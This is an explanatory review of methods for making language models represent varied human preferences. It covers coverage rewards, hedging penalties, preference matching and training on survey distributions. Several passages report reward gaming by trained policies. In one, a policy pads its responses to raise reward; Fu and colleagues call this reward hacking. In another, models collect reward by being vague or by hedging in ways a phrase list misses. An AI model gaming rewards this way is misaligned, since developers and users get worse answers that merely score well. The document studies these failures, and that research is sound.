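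Maximising this reward can still lead the policy to produce one kind of response, but that does less harm here because the response contains the variety. Similarly, the two-part explanation of Schrödinger's cat could go to every user and still offer variety.

After this training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.7 on average across the test situations, with no instruction in the prompt to give several perspectives. With such an instruction, the untrained version scored 27.2 and GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 39.2.

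The advantage was much smaller on questions from a different source. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with a language model as judge, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.359 and the prompted one 0.326. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, higher than every model Fu and colleagues trained. In the first comparison, the training and test situations came from the same dataset. A language model wrote the perspectives in that dataset, and people then reviewed them. The policy probably learned in part what qualifies as a perspective in that dataset. Fu and colleagues warn that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups.

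Fu and colleagues also tried training without the uniqueness reward. Responses began to grow longer after about 20 training steps and kept growing, whereas with the reward their length levelled off. The longer responses covered no more perspectives. On situations with five perspectives, their average score was 53.9, compared with 54.6 with the reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the average score to 43.7 and raised the share of distinct perspectives only from 97.7% to 99.0%.

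### Vagueness as a way to collect reward

A policy can also increase its reward by making less specific claims. Suppose a model describes a photograph of a car and is 70% sure that the car is red and 25% sure that it is orange. A judge gives one point for every claim that the photograph supports, and accepts "red or orange" if either colour is right. On average, "red" scores 0.70 points and "red or orange" scores 0.95. A list of every colour would score a full point, even though it would tell the reader nothing about the car's colour.

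*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found a similar problem when training a model to write long image captions. When a judge gave each caption one overall score, the captions quickly became shorter, with fewer false claims but more omissions. In the alternative method, the judge lists the differences between the caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and counts false claims and omissions separately.

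The judge's instructions treat a vague claim as an error if the image is clear, and accept it if the image really is ambiguous. The method then applies a further penalty to repeated hedging:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of vague phrases in the caption, such as "possibly", "looks like", "roughly" or "hard to tell", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with seven vague phrases has five too many, so it keeps 61% of its reward.

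Without the penalty, the trained model's captions contained 1.75 vague phrases per 100 words. With it, they contained 0.89, so a 200-word caption had about two vague phrases instead of three or four. The average number of false claims per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, while the number of missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The number of errors compared with a strong model's captions also rose, from 0.52 to 0.68. The penalty reduced hedging as intended but didn't clearly make the captions more accurate.

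Counting phrases also doesn't check whether the image justifies the doubt, so a caption can lose reward for honestly hedging about a blurred photograph. And a model can be vague without using a listed phrase, for example by writing "a vehicle" instead of "a red car". *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a model may find hedges that the list misses.

A judge can't check a chatbot's answer about gun restrictions against an image, but the incentive to say little is the same whenever the reward falls sharply for statements that some people dislike and only slightly for omissions. A strong penalty on disagreement creates this incentive, because nobody has a reason to give an empty answer a very low score. A coverage reward creates the opposite incentive, to pad the answer with more views. A developer who uses either needs a second measure to catch the empty answers or padding it encourages, as the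 uniqueness reward does for padding.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for contested questions that limit how their models should hedge. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default take an objective point of view, describing the significant perspectives fairly and giving more attention to those with better support. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions. It should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but should state plainly what clear evidence shows. Both documents allow a model to withhold its opinion, but it should still supply the arguments and facts.

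When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others. It reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet in the political part of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 had slightly higher coverage than Llama 4 (0.29 against 0.26), which is no evidence that reducing slant also made more people feel represented. An instruction to present both sides is also inadequate when an issue has more than two, as with the six viewpoints on gun control.

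### False balance and blandness

Critics object that hedging creates false balance when the evidence favours one side. Optimising against a predicted distribution of scores does not prevent this. Suppose 70% of users score a correct answer 9, and the other 30%, who believe a popular myth, score it 2. The mean is 6.9 and the variance 10.29. If the developer subtracts more than about 0.087 times the variance from the mean, the correct answer ranks below a vague one that everyone scores 6. The distribution does not show whether users disagree about facts, values or writing style, because each disagreement could produce the same scores.

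Measures of coverage can make the problem worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, which a popular falsehood can meet because many people agree with it. Weighting views by popularity doesn't help, because it counts believers instead of evidence. As a safeguard, Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for questions on which people disagree about values and avoided ones that facts alone could settle.

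A developer can apply the same safeguard within a single answer. Whether a gun law reduces deaths is a question of evidence, while how to weigh those deaths against a right to own guns is a question of values. A good answer can be as definite about the first as the evidence allows and set out several views on the second. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* similarly accepts a hedge only where the image is unclear.

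This reply is convincing in principle, but it still requires a judgement about when the evidence is clear. A language model making that judgement may be too confident, like the judges that rejected cranberry juice based on mixed results. The developer would then have replaced false balance with false certainty. Having people check the evidence before training can reduce both errors, but is practical only for a limited set of questions.

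The other objection is that hedging makes answers bland when people just have different tastes. One MultiPref prompt asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and annotators disagreed about which version was better. A recipe halfway between the two might please nobody. In the Schrödinger example, a penalty of more than 0.187 times the variance would rank the compromise above A even if everyone scored the compromise at 4.

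Defenders of hedging can reply that this is an argument against compromises, and that other hedges avoid the problem. Asked for a short poem, a model can write two in different styles or ask which style the user would like, and neither takes the reader much time. These hedges work less well for a novel chapter, where a second version takes much longer to read, or when users can't describe what they want until they see it. In those cases one response can't serve every taste, and the model has to choose a style or vary it from one user to the next.

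## An objective whose optimum reproduces the preference distribution

A language model that gives different users different answers needs a rule for how often to give each one. Xiao and colleagues propose taking the frequencies from the reward model. If the reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer the short explanation of Schrödinger's cat to the detailed one, and these are the only two answers, the language model should give the short one 60% of the time. They call this preference matching. Training with a KL penalty doesn't generally achieve it, because the optimum also depends on the reference model and the penalty's weight, β. The trained model can end up almost never giving the answer that a minority prefers.

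Formally, a policy matches a reward model $r$ if, for every prompt,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to any number of responses. Xiao and colleagues require the match only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, since a question with one correct answer should get that answer every time.

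### Deriving the training term

Take a prompt with $k$ possible responses, whose rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The policy gives them probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$. Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function $R$ of each response's own probability to its reward, and ask which $R$ makes the matching policy optimal. The problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\left(r_i + R(\pi_i)\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i = 1$$

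As with the KL penalty, the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ must equal the same constant at the optimum, written here as $-\lambda$:

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = -\lambda$$

If the optimum is the matching policy, then $\pi_i = e^{r_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator of the definition. Taking logarithms gives $r_i = \log \pi_i + \log Z$. Substituting this removes the rewards from the condition:

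$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

A response can have any probability between 0 and 1, depending on the rewards, so the equation has to hold for every value of $\pi$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating twice and dividing by $\pi$ gives the solution:

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

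The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect training, because the average of $C_1$ over the policy's outputs is $C_1$ for any policy, and the average of $C_2/\pi$ is $kC_2$. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability.

This shows that no other function of the probability can work. Two lines of algebra show that $-\log\pi$ does work. Since $r(y) = \log \pi^*(y) + \log Z$,

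$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\right] = \log Z + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$
$$= \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the matching policy is the only optimum. With rewards of 0.405 for A and 0 for B, the objective is 0.405 when the policy always gives A, 0.896 when it gives each half the time, and 0.916, its maximum, when it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

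The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. It also relies on the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula. Xiao and colleagues offer a general version that replaces the exponential with another increasing function $g$. Their derivation treats dividing by the sum of the $g(r)$ values as if it shifted every reward equally, which is true only of the exponential. If $g(r) = r$ and two responses have rewards of 3 and 2, the target is 60/40, but the term they derive makes the policy always give the first response.

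### Why the weight on entropy must be 1

An older method, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, also adds entropy to the reward, but with an adjustable weight $w$ that developers tune for performance. At its optimum, the model gives each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/w}$, where $r$ is the reward. Only a weight of 1 reproduces the preference distribution. If people prefer A 60% of the time, the model gives A 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1, 69% with a weight of 0.5, and 55% with a weight of 2.

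That weight is correct only if the rewards are in Bradley-Terry units, where a gap of 0.405 means a 60/40 preference. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the target, and Xiao and colleagues subtract the average reward to keep training stable. Multiplying the rewards does change it, so if a developer doubles them and leaves the weight at 1, A's share rises from 60% to 69%.

Rescaling can also correct an overconfident reward model. A model that has overfitted its training comparisons may produce a reward gap of 0.81 where the true gap is 0.405, and dividing its rewards by 2 then restores the 60/40 split. Xiao and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat the scale as adjustable in their experiments. A developer could use new comparisons to choose a scale at which, among pairs where the rescaled model predicts a 60% preference, about 60% of raters choose the predicted winner.

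### Nonsense and how to exclude it

Plain preference matching failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it to OPT-1.3B. They report perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives each token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343.56 after preference matching. Llama-2-7B did better, with 5.48 after RLHF and 7.15 after preference matching, though one of its published samples repeats the word "thank" hundreds of times.

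The likely cause is the number of meaningless strings. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens. Suppose one of them is a good answer and all the others receive a reward 100 points lower. Each bad string would have almost no probability, but together they would be nearly 4,000 times as probable as the good answer. A reward model trained on readable text may also fail to give nonsense a low score. The KL penalty avoids this problem because the reference model gives nonsense almost no probability.

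Xiao and colleagues' repair uses the reference model to identify plausible text. For a threshold $t$, the conditional version replaces $-\log\pi(y)$ with

$$\begin{cases} -\log \pi(y) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge t \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) < t \end{cases}$$

Responses above the threshold get probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so their relative probabilities match the reward model. Responses below it get probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, as under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1, which keeps nonsense rare. Which responses are above the threshold now depends on the reference model, so an unusual response that a minority prefers can still be underrepresented.

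The thresholds in the experiments were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, at most three responses to a prompt can qualify, because probabilities add up to 1. A specific hundred-word response almost never has a probability near 0.3, so the training code probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. The theorem is about whole responses, and matching each token's probability doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of whole responses match.

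### The 2024 experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on the HH-RLHF data. They measured how closely the policy's relative probabilities matched the reward model's preferences using the KL divergence introduced earlier, which is 0 when the two match exactly. They also divided the rewards by a number β, which has the rescaling effect described above. The table gives results for two values of β, using whichever threshold produced the lowest divergence.

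| Model and training | Divergence | Length | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, standard | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1, standard | 1.53 | 131 | 0.92 | 5.48 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1, conditional matching | 1.33 | 256 | 0.90 | 6.17 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1, standard | 1.17 | 89 | 1.84 | 6.64 |
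| OPT-1.3B, β = 1, conditional matching | 0.89 | 241 | 1.57 | 6.78 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, standard | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |

The headline results are a 29% reduction in divergence for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and a 41% reduction for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The Llama figures are for β = 1, where the target is the reward model's actual preference. The OPT figures are for β = 0.1, where dividing by β turns a 60/40 preference into a target of about 98/2. At β = 1, OPT-1.3B's divergence fell by 24%.

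Conditional matching reduced the divergence in every comparison, but the policies remained far from the target. A policy that always gave the higher-reward response would have a divergence of at most 0.69. Llama-2-7B's lowest divergence at β = 1 was more than twice that, and OPT-1.3B's lowest across all settings was about equal to it.

The method rewards entropy, yet measured entropy fell in all four comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the policy on responses that are likely under the reference model. Another possible explanation is that replies became longer. The entropy values are near 1, so they are probably averages per token, since a whole reply would have far more. If so, multiplying them by reply length for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 shows that the total entropy of a reply rose from about 113 to about 201. The policy may have gained much of its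 entropy by writing replies more than twice as long, which would not give users more varied answers.

These 2024 results come from small models that were already old. The divergence measures agreement with a reward model, and the experiments don't show whether people found their preferences better represented.

### Later work on related objectives

A closely related objective proved unstable in a later test. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using reward plus entropy and no reference model. They divided the entropy term by the length of the response, because a policy can otherwise increase it by writing more. At a learning rate that suits training with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimised, which means that the learned reward rose while the summaries got worse. A lower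 learning rate stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the entropy term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point. These results suggest that entropy can't replace the reference model as protection against errors in the reward. However, each setting had only one run, and the experiment didn't test exact matching, because dividing by length changes the optimum.

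*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) keeps the reference model but splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards entropy with weight $w$, and the other rewards text that the reference model finds likely, with weight β. The optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/w}\; e^{r(y)/w}$$

Setting $w = \beta$ gives the ordinary KL penalty, while setting $w = 1$ with a small $\beta$ comes close to preference matching. If the reference model gives A 80% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives A 63% with $w = 1$, compared with 99.6% under the ordinary penalty. However, raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.1 has a similar effect to sampling at a temperature of 10, which makes improbable text much more likely. Text quality declined at high temperatures, so the method worked best with $w$ between $\beta$ and 1, which kept answers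 readable but made the policy less proportional to preferences.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy alone, subject to quality staying above a set level. If quality means average reward, the optimum is again proportional to $e^{r/w}$, with the required level determining $w$. This optimum reproduces people's preferences only if the developer chooses the level that makes $w$ equal to 1.

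Some researchers have replaced the reward model with a game. Two policies each answer the prompt, and a policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer to its opponent's. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can raise its payoff by changing only its own answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, both policies always give A at equilibrium, whereas a policy that matched the preferences would give A 60% of the time. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that if the payoff is a smooth function of pairwise preferences and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, it can't always have the matching policy as its only equilibrium. A payoff that includes the number of responses can work, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

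### Choices, favourites and scores

Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to define the matching policy when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The Schrödinger example has this problem once the medium answer C is available. A policy that matched the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards would give A 42.7% of the time, B 24.8% and C 32.5%, so about a third of users would get C although it is nobody's favourite. A policy that gave each answer as often as people like it best would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never.

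Pairwise comparisons can't show which of these policies is right, because they don't determine how many people like each response best. Suppose five equally large groups rank the responses ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA and BAC. A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each with 60% of the vote, as in the original example. But here A and C are each the favourite of 40% of people, and B of 20%. A developer who wants the model to produce each response as often as people favour it has to ask people to choose from the whole set.

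An answer also gets more probability if it can be worded in more ways, because the theorem treats every distinct string as a separate response. If A has one wording and B has ten that all earn the same reward, the policy gives A only 13% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer A to each wording of B.

A distributional reward model predicts scores, but preference matching uses only the probability that one response beats another. If the detail users scored A at 8 instead of 2, they would still prefer B, and the policy would still split its answers 60/40. A developer who put the mean scores of 6.2 and 5.4 into the objective would get A 69% of the time instead of 60%, because the scores are on a ten-point scale and the objective requires rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale.

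The developer could convert the predicted score distributions into a probability that A beats B. If the developer treats the scores as independent draws, that probability is 48%, so the matching policy would give B more often than A.

Preference matching ignores the strength of preferences, which has the advantage that users gain nothing by exaggerating when there are two answers. Under a risk-averse objective, they can gain influence by giving exaggeratedly low scores. With two answers, the preference-matching policy behaves as if it picked a user at random and followed that person's choice. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a strategyproof rule, one under which nobody benefits from misreporting their preferences.

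### What matching costs an individual user

The policy has no information about which kind of user it is answering, so it often gives users of both kinds the wrong answer. The table compares matching with other options from the Schrödinger example.

| Policy | Short-answer users | Detail users | Mean | Users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 9.0 | 2.0 | 6.20 | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.88 | 52% |
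| Always C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 0% |
| Ask about length, then answer | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.00 | 100% |

Matching raises the expected score from 2 to 4.8 for users who prefer detail and lowers it from 9 to 6.6 for users who prefer short answers. The mean falls by 0.32 points, and the share of users who get their favourite falls from 60% to 52%. If a majority of size $p$ prefers one of two answers, always giving that answer satisfies a fraction $p$ of users, while matching satisfies $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of them. The difference is $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which is zero when users are evenly divided and largest when $p$ is 75%, where matching satisfies 62.5% of them.

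The detail user's expected score of 4.8 is also an average of two outcomes, an answer worth 2 points 60% of the time and one worth 9 points 40% of the time. C would give that user 6 points every time and has a higher overall mean than matching, so the case for matching over C is weak for a single answer. Asking about length is better for everyone if users don't mind the extra turn.

Matching makes more sense when the same person sees several answers. A user who wants detail and asks for three independent attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one detailed explanation, whereas a policy that always gives A would never produce one. Someone collecting ideas for a story may welcome varied attempts, even if most of them don't suit them.

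A language model that matches the distribution of raters' choices also reproduces their mistakes. If everyone prefers A but raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, an accurate model of their choices predicts a 90/10 split, and a language model that matches this split gives users the worse answer one time in ten. If 30% of raters believe a popular myth, the language model repeats the myth in 30% of its answers. Restricting the method to matters of taste avoids the second problem, but someone has to decide which prompts qualify.

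A user may also want to know the proportions themselves. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the right choice may depend on whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. The chain would learn little from one sampled recommendation, but it could estimate the split from many samples if the model reproduced customers' preferences. A reward model trained on chatbot comparisons may not capture those preferences, because it predicts which reply a rater would choose, and a rater who would order the meat dish can still prefer a well-written reply recommending the vegan one.

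## Fine-tuning on measured distributions of answers

The restaurant chain could instead ask its customers which dish they would order. If 60% choose the meat dish and 40% the vegan one, a developer can train a language model to give those answers in those proportions. This needs no reward model. It also needs no entropy term to keep the answers varied, because the training target already specifies the proportion of each answer. It does need survey data, and researchers have mostly tried it on questions with a short list of possible answers.

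### Why the loss is lowest at the true shares

Let $P(y)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the model's probability of giving it. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L(Q) = -\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Training cannot change $H(P)$, the entropy of people's answers, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero. As in preference matching, the model's probabilities then equal the true shares. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

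Suppose a survey finds that 60% of the Schrödinger users want a short explanation and 40% a detailed one. If the model answers "short" 60% of the time, the loss is 0.673. It rises to 0.693 if the model answers "short" half the time, to 0.984 at 90%, and to 1.577 at 98%.

Rewarding the model whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent would not teach it the distribution of answers. This is ordinary reward maximisation, and the model would do best by always giving the most common answer, "short". Cross-entropy avoids this because the logarithm makes the loss grow without limit as the probability the model assigns to an answer that people do give approaches zero.

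### Three measures of the remaining gap

Training never reaches the optimum exactly, and researchers measure the remaining gap in several ways. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal. The Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far it moves, needs answers with an order. When neighbouring answers are one step apart, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

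$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Suppose the survey offers short, medium and detailed explanations, and people choose the short one 60% of the time, the detailed one 40% of the time and the medium one never. The table compares two inaccurate models.

| Model's shares (short, medium, detailed) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
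|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Total variation is the same for both models. The Wasserstein distance is lower for the second, because "medium" is closer to "detailed" than "short" is. This measure therefore suits a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely" but not a choice between dishes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the first model, because the second gives 40% of its probability to an answer that nobody chose. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a Wasserstein and a Jensen-Shannon measure to account for both properties.

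Some researchers report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence (0.40 and 0.53 for the two models here). Wasserstein distances also depend on the spacing between answers, so values from different studies are often not comparable.

### Training on opinion surveys

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these survey-training experiments. Its dataset contains about 70,000 distributions, each showing how one group of Americans answered one question. The prompt describes a group, such as people living in the South, and includes the question. The loss is the KL divergence from the distribution of that group's actual answers to the model's probabilities for the option letters.

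They tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They had left Pew's surveys on those topics out of training. For Llama-3-70B, the best prompt without training gave a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.138, and training reduced it to 0.094. Predicting equal shares for every option would score 0.178. Drawing a fresh sample from the same respondents gives 0.031, roughly the best score anyone could expect. Training therefore removed a large part of the avoidable error but left the model about three times as far from the survey as a second sample of people. The improvement was similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

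In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, on 70% of OpinionQA's 1,506 questions. Jo compared this training to temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without retraining it.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
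| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, test questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question scores slightly better than the fine-tuned model, but it requires the true answers to that question, so it can't be used to predict the answers to a new one. A single temperature for all questions is a fairer comparison. It achieves more than half of the improvement, so much of the original error was overconfidence. For example, if a model gives the short answer a probability of 98%, a temperature of about 9.6 lowers it to the correct 60%. But temperature can't change which answer is most likely, so if the model favours the wrong one, raising the temperature can at most make the answers equally likely.

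Jo presented the work at a workshop and tested only this one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But the drop on unseen questions agrees with what Suh and colleagues found in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Improving on the survey itself

A developer who already has survey results for a question could use them directly. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore included the survey sample itself as a baseline, which earlier work had often left out. They took small random samples from five large surveys and treated the full results as the truth. The samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sample gave distances of 0.119 to 0.139, depending on the model, so the fine-tuned models were at best slightly more accurate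 than the samples they were trained on.

Their own method starts with ordinary fine-tuning and adds a second stage, which learns how answers change when one characteristic of the respondents changes. Suppose that beginners choose the short explanation of Schrödinger's cat 70% of the time on phones and 50% on laptops, and that physics students on laptops choose it 40% of the time. Only ten physics students on phones answered the survey, too few for a reliable estimate. If phones have the same effect on both groups, about 60% of them should prefer the short answer, and the second stage trains the model towards that estimate. (The actual method shifts the whole distribution of answers and estimates the shift from many pairs of groups.)

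The second stage reduced the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113. Huang and colleagues calculate that a developer could reach a given accuracy with 53% to 69% less survey data. The gain was smaller when they applied a trained model to new questions and new populations. With Qwen3-32B, the average distance fell from 0.067 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.061. (These tests use different data, so the distances aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

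The method assumes that each characteristic has the same effect whatever the respondent's other characteristics. If physics students don't mind reading long explanations on a phone, the estimate of 60% is wrong, and the second stage moves the model away from the few real answers that would have shown the error. The small groups that the method is meant to help are the most exposed to this error.

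### Transfer to other topics and side effects

Surveys cover few of the questions that users ask, so the method is much more useful if training on some topics improves answers on others. Jo fine-tuned the model separately on each of eight topics, including religion, gender, politics and COVID-19, and tested each version on the others. In all but one combination, the model's answers moved closer to people's. Some of the largest improvements came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions.

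Jo attributes this pattern to correlations between topics, but overconfidence could also explain it. If training on any topic makes the model spread its probability more widely, its answers will improve on nearly all topics, much as they did with a single temperature. Jo compared each version only with the original model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from this general effect and how much from anything the model learned about how opinions on religion relate to opinions on politics.

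After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most of the topics Jo showed from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on opinion questions disturbed how the model uses option letters. When Jo instead trained the model on short answers from *Family Feud*, a game show where contestants guess the most popular survey answers, its MMLU results improved.

However, the *Family Feud* version became worse at creative writing. It stopped partway through about one story in three, repeated a story about a girl in a village more often, and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline, probably because every training example ended after a few words. Its unfinished jokes were more varied than the original model's complete ones, so a developer who measures variety should also check quality.

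### Training on many distributions at once

Training on a wider range of tasks may prevent such narrow habits. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual people's ratings, poems in a given form and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it.

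This method trains on individual answers instead of measured shares. If 60 of 100 respondents answer "short", the average loss over their answers equals the cross-entropy against a 60/40 split, so the optimum is the same. However, training must stop after about one pass over the examples, because further passes can teach the model to memorise particular answers.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text, and compared the results with each developer's instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions. On seven datasets held out of training, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.228 for the instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse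 in one.

A developer who wants realistic proportions could therefore get most of the improvement by using the pretrained model. But these scores cover only the valid answers, and pretrained models gave about half of their probability to text that didn't answer the question. After Spectrum Tuning, more than 90% went to valid answers.

The method also increased the variety of answers on 22 tasks with many correct answers. Given only a description of the task, the tuned version of Gemma 3 12B gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the next best version.

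The tuned models did about as well as the pretrained ones on general benchmarks but worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They also often failed to meet specific requirements, such as answering in exactly five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need one model to match distributions and another to give one good answer.

### Stating the shares and sampling from them

A language model may describe a distribution well and still fail to answer in those proportions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked a model to state the percentage of a group that would choose each option, asked it to write a sequence of 30 answers as if from 30 members of the group, and measured the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. The table gives the average total variation between each of the three resulting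 distributions and real answers about politics, global issues and books.

| Model | Stated percentages | Thirty written answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Equal shares for every option would score 0.363, so the option probabilities did worse than an equal split. These probabilities also determine how often a user who asks the question would get each answer. The middle column slightly overstates the models' error, because even perfect random draws would score 0.115 with a sample of only 30 answers.

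Later work found the same gap when each answer came from a separate request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. Asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, though this required little more than repeating the prompt. Their test on 100 OpinionQA questions is more informative because the prompt didn't contain the shares. GPT-4o's stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the answers it gave in the role of 100 different people.

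Jang and colleagues also measured when the problem develops, using OLMo-2, an open model with public versions from each stage of training. The average total variation from a requested distribution was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after the model learned to imitate example responses, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The first increase came before any training on rewards, so reward maximisation cannot be the only cause. Imitation training normally uses cross-entropy too, but its data may contain only one response to each prompt. That response then has a measured share of 100%, so a model that fits the data well will learn to give it every time.

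*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models described human behaviour more accurately than they simulated it, while models trained on behavioural data tended to do the reverse. One of the models trained on behavioural data, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulation and last at description.

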